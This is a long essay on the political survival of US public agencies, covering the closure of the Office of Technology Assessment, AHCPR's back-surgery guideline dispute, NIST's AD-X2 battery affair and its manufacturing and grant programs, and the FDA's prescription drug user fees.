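OTA nearly survived. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed a smaller version inside the Library of Congress, with a budget of $15 million. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) reports that the House adopted Houghton's version by 228 votes to 201, then refused, by 214 to 213, to add it to the bill. Democrats charged that Republican leaders had ignored two members who were still trying to vote. After an uproar, the leaders agreed to a new vote, which OTA won by 220 to 204, as the Congressional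 Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) shows.

In July the Senate voted 54 to 45 against a similar proposal to save the office, even though the Republicans Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens were among its sponsors. House and Senate negotiators then agreed to close the office, and it shut at the end of September.

Each rescue plan took money from another agency that served Congress, so legislators who wanted to keep OTA had to vote to cut one that many of their colleagues relied on. Packard warned that Houghton's plan would cost the Library of Congress $16.5 million and leave a quarter of its new holdings uncatalogued. In the Senate debate, according to the Congressional Record, an opponent objected that the rescue would take another $7 million from the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditors.

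### Why respected reports had so few defenders

Both sides in a debate often quoted OTA's reports, so neither side could count on the next report to help it. John Gibbons, who ran the office for 14 years, told the *New York Times* reporter Warren Leary, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Leary also reported in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (1995) that supporters thought OTA had become vulnerable because its rules insulated it from most members of Congress.

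Blair agrees. Committee staff read the reports eagerly, but the offices of ordinary members seldom did. He says about a third of Congress was new in 1995, and the new members neither knew nor cared what OTA was. The Congressional Research Service, by contrast, answers questions from individual members, so it has users throughout Congress.

In the 1980s, for example, most utilities were telling John Dingell, the Democrat who chaired the House energy committee, that competition would wreck the power system. An OTA study concluded that deregulation was technically possible if done carefully, and Blair remembers that Dingell was particularly grateful. Customers who stood to gain from cheaper power had little reason to know that OTA had helped. Dingell voted to save OTA in 1995, but he had lost his chairmanship when Republicans took the House.

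The office was also less useful because it was slow. A full assessment took 18 months to two years, and Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, complained that studies came out after Congress had written the laws they were meant to inform. The Federation of American Scientists argues that OTA closed because too few members of Congress ever used it. Its slowness probably contributed to this lack of a clientele.

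AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) warned that OTA could disappear unless constituents told their representatives that they supported it. No organised group was ready to arrange this. Scientists admired the office, but its closure did not threaten their jobs or grants.

### Thirty years of attempts to bring it back

Congress never repealed the law that established OTA, so it could reopen the office with an appropriation alone. Representative Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat, tried to restore some of the office's capabilities in 2004 and lost 252 to 115, as AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004) reports. He failed again in 2010 and 2011. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for the office, but the final law left out the money.

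GAO now does part of OTA's work, and it produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. It then set up a science and technology office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. Blair thinks GAO has not matched OTA's peer review or its access to outside experts. Even so, a partial replacement weakens the case for reviving OTA. When Congress commissioned a study of its need for technical advice in 2018, the reviewers did not evaluate reopening OTA, because Congress was already building up GAO.

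The latest attempt began in October 2026, when four Democrats and one Republican introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks, which addresses the old complaint about speed. But the bill specified no funding, and Congress had only about two months left to pass it (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*).

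### A guideline on back pain

OTA had critics, but none of them had much to gain financially from closing it. AHCPR made an enemy that did.

Congress created AHCPR in 1989 with little opposition. The agency paid research teams to review the evidence on common treatments and convened expert panels to write guidelines for doctors. One team studied low back pain and found that spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae, had no evidence to support it and that complications were common. In December 1994 the agency published a guideline on acute low back problems. The panel that wrote it was highly critical of surgery. According to Dynamic Chiropractic, a trade publication, the panel pointed to documented cases of patients who had undergone as many as 20 spine operations.

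The agency had no power to forbid an operation, but insurers and public health programs could cite its conclusions to justify not paying for one. The North American Spine Society, which represents back surgeons, had already raised this concern in a 1994 letter to the journal *Spine*. In the letter, the society also attacked the researchers' methods and accused the agency of wasting taxpayers' money.

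*AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (2003) gives the fullest account of the campaign, and The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record* quotes it at length. Neil Kahanovitz, a back surgeon in Virginia, founded a lobbying group called the Center for Patient Advocacy and organised letters to Congress. He also used personal contacts, including a patient who worked for Representative Henry Bonilla of Texas. Bonilla and two other Republicans then led a House effort to end the agency's funding. Spine surgeons in Texas ran their own campaign, and a company that made screws for fusion operations asked a court to block the guideline.

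AHCPR narrowly escaped elimination. Its budget was still in danger the following summer, when a House subcommittee cut $19 million and restored it the same day, bringing the total to $125 million. Gaus (1996), the agency's administrator, credited the reversal to "broad-based support from the health care industry."

### Why the surgeons were easier to organise than the patients

A surgeon who performs fusions can read a guideline critical of the operation and estimate the lost income within a week. Surgeons also already had a professional society with staff, a journal and members in many congressional districts. A patient who avoids a needless operation because a doctor read the guideline may never hear of the agency, and cannot know how the operation would have gone. This is what Wilson calls entrepreneurial politics, but the agency's benefits were even harder to see than those of cleaner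 air.

Florida based its own back pain guideline largely on AHCPR's and expected to save nearly $100 million, according to Research Activities, the agency's newsletter. Chiropractors also had reason to welcome the agency's guideline, because AHCPR's panel found that spinal manipulation could help in the first month of pain. But the doctors who were supposed to use the agency's work did not yet depend on it. GAO told Congress that primary care doctors were not widely using the earliest guidelines.

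An earlier dispute shows that a profession can stop attacking an agency once it finds the agency's research useful. In 1993 eye surgeons attacked a large AHCPR study of cataract operations, but they stopped when its data helped them discredit a GAO report that alleged widespread unnecessary surgery. The data also led a consulting firm to withdraw a guideline that some insurers had used to refuse payment. The back surgeons, by contrast, saw the agency's research only as a threat. The cataract dispute had also never involved the agency's appropriation.

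### How the health agency survived

By April 1996 AHCPR had stopped developing clinical guidelines and would instead supply evidence to private groups, which could write their own. Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR Low Back Guideline Is Obsolete, Says Richard Deyo, MD* reports that Deyo, one of the back pain researchers, blamed the surgeons' letter-writing campaign for ending the guideline program.

AHCPR's retreat removed the surgeons' main grievance and made the agency more useful to organised groups. A medical society or insurer writing its own guideline could now have the agency review the evidence, then decide for itself what to recommend. Managed Care (1999) reported that health agencies and trade groups had come to support AHCPR, and quoted praise for its work from an official of the Health Insurance Association of America.

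In 1999 Congress reauthorised the agency with overwhelming support and renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), dropping the word "policy". It also voted $205 million for fiscal year 2000, well above the $125 million in the 1996 subcommittee bill. Around the same time, *To Err Is Human*, a report on deaths from medical errors, drew attention to patient safety. AHRQ became the lead federal agency for patient safety research, which gave clinicians and hospitals another reason to value it.

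In May 2000 ACP-ASIM, a society of more than 115,000 internal medicine doctors and students, sent Henry Bonilla a letter asking Congress to give AHRQ $300 million (ACP-ASIM 2000). Bonilla had helped lead the attempt to end the agency's funding five years earlier.

In return for this support, the agency gave up its most direct way of telling doctors that a common operation did not work, though it kept its research and most of its money. Private groups could still tell them, using AHRQ's evidence, but some of those groups represented the doctors who performed the operations. A halt in publishing at the US government's AI testing center raises a similar question about what an agency has saved if it no longer publishes the findings that make enemies.

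The new clientele also did not protect the agency permanently. In June 2015 the House Appropriations Committee voted 30 to 21 for a bill to eliminate it, according to PCPCC's *Could AHRQ Really Be Eliminated?* (2015), though the agency survived. In March 2025 the health department announced that it would merge AHRQ with the department's planning and evaluation office to form a new Office of Strategy. The earlier threats had come through appropriations bills, so doctors and hospitals could lobby legislators before a vote, but a department can announce a merger without a legislative vote.

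### Was it only budget politics?

Perhaps clienteles mattered little, and small agencies that Republicans distrusted were vulnerable in 1995. There is good evidence for this. Jim Sasser, a Democratic senator, relayed complaints in 1979 that OTA duplicated other agencies' work and that its studies went unused, yet Democratic majorities kept funding it. The dispute over back surgery had also gone on for years before it threatened AHCPR's budget. Many Republicans associated AHCPR with President Clinton's failed health insurance plan and were ready to believe the surgeons. Bonilla and Joe Barton, another Texas Republican whose support Kahanovitz had won, also voted against keeping OTA.

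Partisan control explains the timing well, but not why OTA closed while other congressional agencies survived. GAO lost 39 percent of its staff between 1992 and 1998 but stayed open. In *The Death of an Agency*, Bimber (1998) argues that Congress picked OTA because it had a tiny budget, little visibility and no constituency. On his account, the new majority wanted to look thrifty, and closing OTA let it do so without confronting the powerful interests that stood in the way of larger cuts.

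AHCPR's recovery is harder to explain by party control. Republicans held both houses in 1995, when Congress nearly abolished the agency, and in 1999, when Congress renewed it. In between, the agency had dropped its guidelines and gained support from doctors and insurers. But the federal budget had also moved from deficit to surplus, and the fight over Clinton's health plan had faded, so the recovery cannot be credited to the new supporters alone. It is also impossible to tell from this one case whether the agency benefited more from gaining supporters or from no longer provoking the surgeons, because it did both at once.

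## NIST before AI: a battery additive and two industrial programs

In 1953 a California businessman whose battery additive had failed government tests helped force out the director of the National Bureau of Standards, but scientists got the director his job back. Like the back surgeons of 1994, the businessman responded to an unwelcome finding by going after the agency behind it. The Bureau is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department that also tests AI models.

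NIST later ran two programs to help American industry. The Advanced Technology Program gave companies grants for risky research, and Congress ended it in 2007. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership advises small manufacturers through a network of local centers, and it has survived repeated attempts to end its federal funding.

### A powder for dead batteries

A lead-acid car battery that sits discharged for a long time becomes hard to recharge, because the fine lead sulfate crystals on its plates grow into a compact mass that the acid can barely reach. In the late 1940s Jess Ritchie, a self-taught engineer in Oakland, began selling a powder called AD-X2 that he said would prevent this and revive batteries that had already failed. According to an early brochure, AD-X2 would restore about 70 percent of discarded batteries with this problem.

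AD-X2 was mostly sodium sulfate (Glauber's salt) and magnesium sulfate (Epsom salt), according to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, NIST's own history of the affair. The Bureau had been testing battery additives since 1919 and had never found one that helped. In 1931 it published a circular that condemned additives as a class but named no brands, because its policy was not to endorse or condemn particular products. Ritchie wanted AD-X2 exempted from this judgment, and he had a respected chemist as his consultant and many letters from satisfied customers.

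The Bureau tested AD-X2 several times, mainly for the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, and the Post Office, which was investigating mail fraud. In 1952 Allen Astin, the physicist who ran the Bureau, agreed to a test based on Ritchie's own procedure. Half the batteries got AD-X2, and only Astin knew which ones. A panel that included Ritchie's own people inspected plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart. Ritchie rejected the result, complaining that the staff had changed his procedure.

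That December a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that AD-X2 did have effects on batteries. The Bureau tried to reproduce eight of these effects and confirmed one. Treated cells formed smaller bubbles while charging, but only in the very dilute acid of a nearly flat battery. Many customers were probably happy with AD-X2 because the packet came with sensible instructions. Cleaning a battery and charging it slowly will often improve it without any powder.

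### How the director lost his job

After the Bureau published its results in 1951, Ritchie's sales fell from $75,000 in the first quarter of the year to $40,000 in the last. He asked his distributors to write to their senators, and 28 senators wrote to the Bureau in the second half of that year. Motorists, who stood to save only the price of a packet of useless additive, did not organise a campaign.

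The Bureau had allies in industry, but they made its position worse. Battery manufacturers disliked AD-X2 because Ritchie's dealers used it to recondition old batteries and sell them cheaply, and their trade association urged the Federal Trade Commission to act. Blake O'Connor, a Senate small business committee staffer who took up Ritchie's case, saw the manufacturers' opposition as a sign that the product worked. The committee later issued a press release suggesting that the Bureau's scientists had worked on batteries for too long to give AD-X2 a fair trial.

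The 1952 election brought in a Commerce Secretary who was more receptive to Ritchie. Sinclair Weeks, President Eisenhower's appointee, was a businessman who wanted to show support for small firms, and he had served on the board of a company that had used AD-X2 and liked it. On February 24, 1953, the Post Office began returning Ritchie's mail to its senders marked "Fraudulent". Weeks intervened with the postmaster general, who suspended the order after three days. In late March one of Weeks's assistant secretaries asked Astin to resign. Weeks told the Senate committee that he was "not a man of science", but that the Bureau had not been objective enough because "they discount entirely the play of the market place".

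### How scientists got him back

According to Martin (2025), a historian of science, a campaign began the day the news broke, when a former president of the American Physical Society telephoned Enrico Fermi, then its president, to ask for a response. The society and the Federation of American Scientists both issued protests within eight days. On May 1, Astin spoke to about 500 physicists about the Bureau's values, according to APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024).

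The protests filled the newspapers, and scientists also had leverage over Weeks because he needed their labor and their approval. As many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to quit, and the head of its weapons work warned that losing them would set back the country's guided missile program. Weeks also wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the AD-X2 tests, but its president, Detlev Bronk, refused unless Astin stayed on in the meantime. Weeks gave way on April 17, one day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect. In August he reinstated Astin permanently, on the unanimous advice of the Bureau's outside visiting committee.

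The Academy's reviewers did not report until the end of October. Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) quotes them as calling the Bureau's battery testing "excellent" and finding the evidence adequate to support its position that AD-X2 was "without merit". Astin already had his job back by then, so this finding cannot have saved him. Martin calls the outcome a political and institutional victory rather than a factual one, and the visiting committee's behavior supports his view. Its members had doubts about Astin and at first considered using the dispute to install someone they preferred. They backed him once the dispute was about whether politicians or scientists would control scientific institutions.

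Ritchie also won. The Post Office permanently cancelled its fraud order in August 1953, and the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its complaint in 1956, after its hearing examiner decided that customers' testimony offset the laboratory evidence. The Commerce Department had ordered the Bureau to stop distributing its publications on battery additives, and apparently never lifted the ban. The Bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products. Its defenders had saved its director and much of its independence, but not its warnings to consumers about what not to buy, which were a small part of its work. AHCPR retreated in a similar way when it stopped writing guidelines.

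The Bureau also lost 2,000 staff, whom the government moved to military laboratories in September 1953. The idea came from a committee of leading scientists and engineers whom Weeks had asked to study the Bureau, which suggests the move wasn't a punishment. The committee thought weapons work had grown too large and wanted the Bureau to do much more basic research. Scientists had defended the agency, and they used their new influence to push it towards the work they valued most.

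### Grants for companies

The Advanced Technology Program began making grants around 1990. It shared the cost of research that might bring large returns but was too risky to attract private investors. By the end of 2007 it had funded 824 projects with about $2.4 billion of federal money, and companies had contributed $2.2 billion of their own.

Opponents called the program "corporate welfare" (Congressional Research Service, 2008) because they thought companies should pay for their own applied research. Riedl (2005), writing for the Heritage Foundation, wanted Congress to close more than 150 programs, starting with this one. He argued that legislators needed to end low-priority programs like it before they could reform politically sensitive ones such as Social Security. Cutting the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 had carried similarly little political risk.

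The program was an easy target even though some of the country's largest companies benefited from it. Small businesses, or joint projects they led, won almost 68 percent of the awards. But by critics' count, 39 of the country's 500 largest companies received 35 percent of the money between 1990 and 2004, and five of them (IBM, General Electric, General Motors, 3M and Motorola) received $376 million.

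Opponents could make headlines with that sum, but it gave the five companies little reason to lobby. Spread over fifteen years, it came to about $5 million a year for each company, and each had annual revenue of roughly $20 billion or more. The grants were therefore worth at most about one dollar in every $4,000 of revenue. It made sense for companies of that size to save their influence for taxes and trade. The small companies needed the money far more, but each grant paid for one project, and a company that had finished its project could not count on winning again. Future winners did not yet know that they would benefit. Support from recipients was bound to be uneven, because the companies with the best lobbyists needed the grants least.

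President George W. Bush requested no money for the program in fiscal year 2008. Democrats had just taken control of Congress, and according to the Congressional Research Service, the House passed a bill giving the program $93.1 million and the Senate passed one giving it $100 million. Yet a 2007 law on science and competitiveness repealed the program and created a smaller replacement, the Technology Innovation Program. Congress limited the new grants to small and medium-sized firms, apparently to avoid the complaint about large firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Technology Innovation Program*. It also told NIST to keep paying existing grants on their original terms, so companies already receiving money had no immediate reason to fight the repeal.

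The replacement program received $65.2 million, 17.6 percent less than the old program had received the year before, according to Schacht's *The Advanced Technology Program* (2008). Physics Today's *Revamped grants program offers R&D funds for critical national needs* (2008) reported that the director had only $8 million of this to invest in new work. The replacement closed within about five years.

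### Centers for small manufacturers

Congress authorized the Manufacturing Extension Partnership in 1988, and it grew into a network of 51 centers covering every state and Puerto Rico. The centers, many of them nonprofits, help small and medium-sized manufacturers improve production, adopt new technology and strengthen their supply chains. A center must cover at least half its costs from non-federal sources, such as state governments and client fees.

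Presidents have often tried to cut the program. Bush proposed reducing its funding to $46.3 million for 2008, but Congress gave it $89.6 million. The first Trump administration repeatedly proposed eliminating nearly all of its funding, and Congress restored the money each time, Manufacturing Dive reported.

In 2025 the second Trump administration tried a method that required no vote. NIST funds each center through an agreement that it must periodically renew. On April 1 it told ten centers whose agreements had run out that it would not renew them. Peters and Cantwell (2025), two Democratic senators, complained that NIST had not consulted Congress. House Science Committee Democrats' *Science Committee Members Blast Trump Administration for its Attack on American Manufacturing* (2025) lists their states as Delaware, Hawaii, Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Mississippi, Nevada, New Mexico, North Dakota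 and Wyoming.

The centers started lobbying at once. Maine's center, which stood to lose $1.16 million a year, began contacting its supporters, according to *Key manufacturing resource in Maine could lose all federal funding* (2025). More than 80 House Democrats signed a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Republicans also had reason to object, since the list included the home states of Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, and Jerry Moran, who chaired its subcommittee for NIST's budget. NIST reversed its decision within about two weeks, but the money would last only until the end of the fiscal year, according to *Davids Secures Temporary Win for Kansas Manufacturers, Pushes for Permanent Fix* (2025), from Representative Davids' office.

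The reprieve ended on October 10, when NIST's acting director wrote that the agency would end the federal program because it did not fit Lutnick's priorities, as IndustryWeek reported in *Trump Administration Plans to Defund MEPs Next Year, Ignoring Congress’ Allocation*. Congress funded it anyway. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows $175 million for the program in both 2025 and 2026. For 2027 the administration requested no money for the program and asked to raise the budget of NIST's AI testing center from $11 million to $28 million. The House's draft budget again included $175 million for the manufacturing centers.

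The network has not run normally despite a full appropriation. In spring 2026 Alaska and California had no center, and NIST had suspended Ohio's pending an audit, according to IndustryWeek's *8 States Return to Manufacturing Partnership Map*. A June letter released by the Office of Senator Peters (2026) attributed hiring freezes and layoffs at 90 percent of centers to the uncertainty. The Commerce Department explained its scrutiny by citing its inspector general's investigations into matters that included limits on executive pay. In July, *13 Manufacturing Extension Partnerships in Funding Limbo* (Putre, 2026) reported that NIST was late with another 13 renewals.

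The latest news is better for the centers. In July, NIST opened a competition to run 14 of them, and in September it awarded more than $30 million to centers in 11 states and Puerto Rico (NIST, 2026). Ohio also got its funding back, and the program's clients there now run it through their lobby group, the state's manufacturers' association, in place of the state government (Putre, 2026, *Ohio Manufacturing Extension Partnership Funding Restored*).

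### Why Congress kept one and dropped the other

| | Advanced Technology Program | Manufacturing Extension Partnership |
|---|---|---|
| **Federal money** | About $79 million in 2007, its last year | $89.6 million in 2008, $175 million in 2026 |
| **Clients** | Companies of all sizes, through 824 projects | Small and medium-sized manufacturers, through 51 centers at full strength |
| **Location** | Wherever the winning companies were | Every state and Puerto Rico, with recent gaps |
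| **Matching money** | From the companies themselves | From states, client fees and other sources |
| **What clients would lose** | The chance of a future grant | Continuing help from a local center |

The manufacturing program's centers probably explain why Congress treated the two programs differently better than budget size does. The program had the larger budget in 2007, but both were small by federal standards. If NIST passed on the whole $175 million, each of the 51 centers would receive an average of about $3.4 million a year. A manufacturer with fifteen employees will not hire a lobbyist to protect occasional advice, but a center will lobby because its staff would lose their jobs without the program. The center also already knows which local firms it has helped and who represents them in Congress. This gets around the free-rider problem in much the same way as the attorneys who lived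 off Civil War pensions did.

Geographic spread alone would not have protected the manufacturing program. The Model Cities program also reached most of the country, but it died because no place received enough from it to care whether it survived. The manufacturing program put a permanent organisation with paid staff in each state. Where a state contributes money, its governor and legislature also have an investment to protect. The grant program's matching funds came from companies, so it gave state governments no such stake.

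The centers may have survived because they work. *Trump Administration Moves to Gut Program That Helps Small Manufacturers* describes senators citing a study by Summit Consulting and the Upjohn Institute, which put the financial return at more than 17 to 1 on the $175 million spent in 2023. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Defend American Manufacturing Act* (2026), a summary of a bill to keep the centers open, credits them with an estimated $152.2 billion in new sales since 1988. Supporters chose these figures, and without a comparable estimate for the grant program, we can't tell which program was better value. But the White House had access to the same evaluations as Congress and still kept asking for zero funding. Legislators had an extra reason to believe the evaluations, since almost all of them represented a state with a center.

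Party control predicts who attacks these programs better than it predicts whether the programs survive. Bush and Trump, both Republicans, tried to cut them. But the grant program lasted through twelve years of Republican majorities in the House and ended under a Democratic Congress. Republican Congresses have also repeatedly funded the manufacturing centers against a Republican president's wishes. Of the ten centers that NIST tried to drop in April 2025, six were in states that had voted for Trump the year before.

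Two programs are too few to separate the effect of geography from that of their other differences. One gave cash to companies, some of them very large, and the other gave advice to small ones. The Technology Innovation Program provides a little more evidence. It excluded large companies but still awarded grants through national competitions, and it did not last, which suggests that funding well-known companies was not the earlier grant program's only weakness.

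California is a harder case for the geographic explanation. It is the largest manufacturing state, with more than 35,000 manufacturers, and has the biggest House delegation, so if votes were all that mattered, its center should have been the safest in the country. Yet in June 2026 the Office of Representative Torres (2026) published a letter pleading with Lutnick to hold a competition for a new center. Members of Congress from every state can vote to fund the program, but the Commerce Department decides which centers get the money and when. Having a clientele in every state has helped protect the program's total budget much more than it has protected any single center from officials who want to close it.

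## User fees at the US Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new medicines companies may sell in the United States, and since 1992 it has charged those companies part of the cost of its reviews. Unlike NIST's manufacturing centers, which gained a clientele by helping firms, the FDA gained one while charging them, because it promised faster decisions in return.

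From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained more about how long the FDA took to approve drugs than about the drugs it rejected. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA). Under this law, drug companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and the FDA commits to deadlines for reviewing drugs. The law expires every five years. Congress has renewed it six times, and the current version expires on September 30, 2027.

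### What companies pay

A company pays an application fee when it asks the FDA to approve a drug, and an annual program fee for each approved prescription product, up to five per application. It pays half the application fee if approval doesn't require clinical trial data. In fiscal year 2025 the full application fee was $4.3 million and the program fee just over $400,000, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug and device regulation. Lachman Consultants (2026) called it unusual that the 2027 rates are lower than the previous year's.

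These fees are small compared with the sales a company gains from earlier approval. A drug with sales of $365 million a year brings in $1 million a day, so its maker recovers the application fee if approval comes five days sooner.

The law sets the fees so that 80 percent of the revenue comes from program fees, which are steadier than application fees. In fiscal year 2024 application fees came in 25 percent below the estimate, but program fees were 6 percent above it and total revenue was almost exactly on target. Drugs for rare diseases and a small company's first application are usually exempt from application fees. FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* also shows that in 2025 the equivalent of about 51 full applications were exempt, while fees were paid on 68. The program collected fees on 2,781 products that year, so it did not depend on a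 few large payers, as a fee on AI developers might.

Fees covered 7 percent of the cost of the drug-review program in fiscal year 1993 and 75 percent in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). By 2025 the share was 77 percent, or $1.36 billion out of $1.76 billion.

### The funding trigger

Congress could have used the new fees as a reason to stop funding drug review. To prevent this, the law lets the FDA collect and spend the fees only if public funding stays above minimums known as triggers. Each minimum is the 1997 amount adjusted for inflation.

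| | Minimum in fiscal year 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| **Congress's appropriation for FDA salaries and expenses** | $1.59 billion | $3.52 billion |
| **Appropriated money the FDA spent on drug review** | $288 million | $399 million |

Congress must also specify the amount of fees in each year's appropriation law, so the FDA still needs its permission to use industry's money.

The trigger gives drug companies a reason to defend the FDA's public funding as well as their own fees. If appropriated spending on drug review fell below $288 million, the agency would lose access to fees worth more than four times as much, and companies would lose the reviewers those fees pay for. But the FDA could now spend 28 percent less public money on drug review and still meet that minimum.

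The trigger also did not stop fees from becoming the main source of money. Public spending on drug review has grown faster than inflation since 1997, but fees have grown much faster. Over the program's first five years, the FDA spent $292 million in fees, less than a quarter of the fees it spent in 2025. The fee formula allows for a growing workload, but the trigger allows only for inflation.

### Deadlines and the talks that set them

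The FDA aims to decide on 90 percent of standard applications within 10 months, and of priority applications, which cover drugs that would significantly improve on existing treatments, within six months. A 1997 law shortened the standard deadline from 12 months. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the FDA now counts the time from the end of a 60-day filing period.

The FDA can meet a deadline without approving the drug by sending a "complete response letter", in which it declines to approve the application in its current form and lists the problems. The company can then fix the problems and apply again, so the FDA may take years to approve a particular drug even if it meets every deadline.

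The FDA negotiates the deadlines with industry before each renewal and sets them out in a commitment letter, not in the law itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged. The FDA has a strong reason to meet the deadlines, because companies might not support the next renewal if it missed them, and many of its reviewers' jobs depend on the fees.

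Other groups can comment, but they get much less of the agency's time. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII*, a public log of the latest talks, lists 57 sessions with industry and three with other stakeholders, such as patient and consumer groups, between early November 2025 and early January 2026. When the talks ended, these groups asked the FDA to hold short meetings to explain the technical material and asked whether it would publish its recommended changes to the law. FDA staff agreed to consider both requests.

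Reviews have become much faster since 1992. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives an average review time of 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter from the country's largest business lobby, compares an average of more than 29 months in 1992 with a current median of 12 months for standard applications and eight for priority ones. This probably exaggerates the improvement, because a few very slow reviews raise an average much more than a median. The Chamber also points out that 70 percent of new medicines used to be approved abroad first, whereas about 70 percent are now approved first in the United States.

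### Why expiry produces lobbying

Most of the policies in Freitas-Groff's referendum study seem to have lasted because people stopped paying attention to them, but PDUFA expires unless Congress renews it. If it lapses, the FDA loses its authority to collect the fees that pay for three-quarters of drug review, and both the agency and the companies know the deadline.

Companies therefore organise to support the program every five years. *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026), a briefing from the trade association Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), shows that companies and patient groups were already involved in the next renewal more than a year before the deadline. In its letter, the Chamber warns of longer reviews and delayed treatments, and asks Congress to act well before the deadline. It has reason to worry about timing, since President Biden signed the last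 renewal on September 30, 2022, the day the previous version expired.

Expiry also gives legislators a reason to want the renewal bill. The Congressional Research Service notes that people often treat it as "must pass" legislation, and Congress generally uses it to change other FDA policies. A member who cares little about review times may still support the bill because they want another provision in it.

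The five-year expiry date helps the user-fee program only because the program already has organised clients. An expiry date would not have helped the Office of Technology Assessment, which had few users ready to fight for it. Expiry also has a drawback for the FDA, because every five years industry gets another chance to negotiate review deadlines with an agency that needs the talks to succeed.

### The renewal due in 2027

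The next prescription drug user fee agreement would cover fiscal years 2028 to 2032. The FDA opened the process with a public meeting in July 2025, where its commissioner, Marty Makary, suggested lower fees. Technical talks with industry ended in May 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII*, and the FDA published the proposed commitment letter in August. The health secretary must send the agreement to Congress by January 15, 2027.

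According to BIO's *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026), the proposal keeps the existing review deadlines and adds outside assessments of why some applications fail on the first attempt. It would also give companies two new meetings with the FDA about problems at their factories, a leading cause of delayed approvals. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes a one-time deadline extension that the FDA could use at its discretion. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, called the deal the first in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than its predecessor and to involve less hiring.

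Industry supports the renewal, and in August BIO promised to work with Congress to pass it on time. RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports that a top FDA official did not expect the November 2026 congressional elections to affect the renewal. Congress has not yet passed it, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that legislators will decide its final wording.

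### What the 2025 staff cuts showed

In 2025 the Trump administration cut the FDA's staff even though companies were paying for most of the drug-review program. The fees may have softened the effect. The FDA's financial report shows that staff time on drug review rose over the fiscal year, from the equivalent of 5,001 full-time employees to 5,153. But this figure includes paid leave, and the fiscal year began in October 2024, before the administration took office. At the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, which accounts for most of that time, staff time fell slightly, from 3,528 to 3,487.

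Hiring and spending show the limits of the protection more clearly. By the end of the fiscal year, the center had filled only one of four reviewer positions created to handle a growing workload. Fee spending on operating costs, such as contracts, fell from $254 million to $168 million, which the FDA called a one-time reduction. Its unspent fees grew from $297 million to $414 million.

Companies can't force the FDA to spend their fees on reviewers. The fees go into a common pool, and unspent money stays there for later years. If this reserve would exceed 14 weeks of operating costs, the law requires the FDA to charge less. An administration that refuses to hire can therefore shrink the program's income as well as its staff. Lachman Consultants wondered whether the staff cuts had helped lower the 2027 fees, but this was a guess. The FDA also expected the cost to be spread across more paying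 applications.

At the end of fiscal year 2025, the reserve could cover about eleven and a half weeks of operations, so drug review could continue for that long if Congress failed to pass a budget. User fees protect the FDA from Congress better than they protect it from the president's appointees, who control hiring. The manufacturing centers had the same weakness when NIST delayed money that Congress had already approved.

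### Are drugs approved just before a deadline less safe?

A reviewer facing a deadline may approve a drug that another month of work would have shown to be dangerous, or approve it with too weak a warning. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) tested this in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by comparing drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines with drugs it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label.

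Carpenter and his colleagues first reported safety problems for 14 percent of drugs approved shortly before FDA deadlines and 3 percent of the others. The FDA then found mistakes in their data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the agency's own records had also missed many. The corrected figures were 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 percent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

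The gap remained after the correction, but it rests on so few cases that a dispute over a handful of warnings can change the conclusion. Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If three of the 13 were counted in the other group instead, the rates would be about 11 and 6 percent.

A later study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), used more data and more controls. It examined 1,034 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. It first estimated the chance each month that a drug still under review would be approved, controlling for the number of staff at the drug center and for differences among the 50 largest companies.

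Approvals clustered just before the deadlines. While the standard deadline was 12 months, the biggest jump in approvals came in month 12. After the deadline moved to 10 months, the biggest jump moved to month 10. Neither month had such a peak before 1992. This pattern is hard to explain except by the deadlines, since nothing about the drugs would make them ready for approval two months sooner just when the deadline changed.

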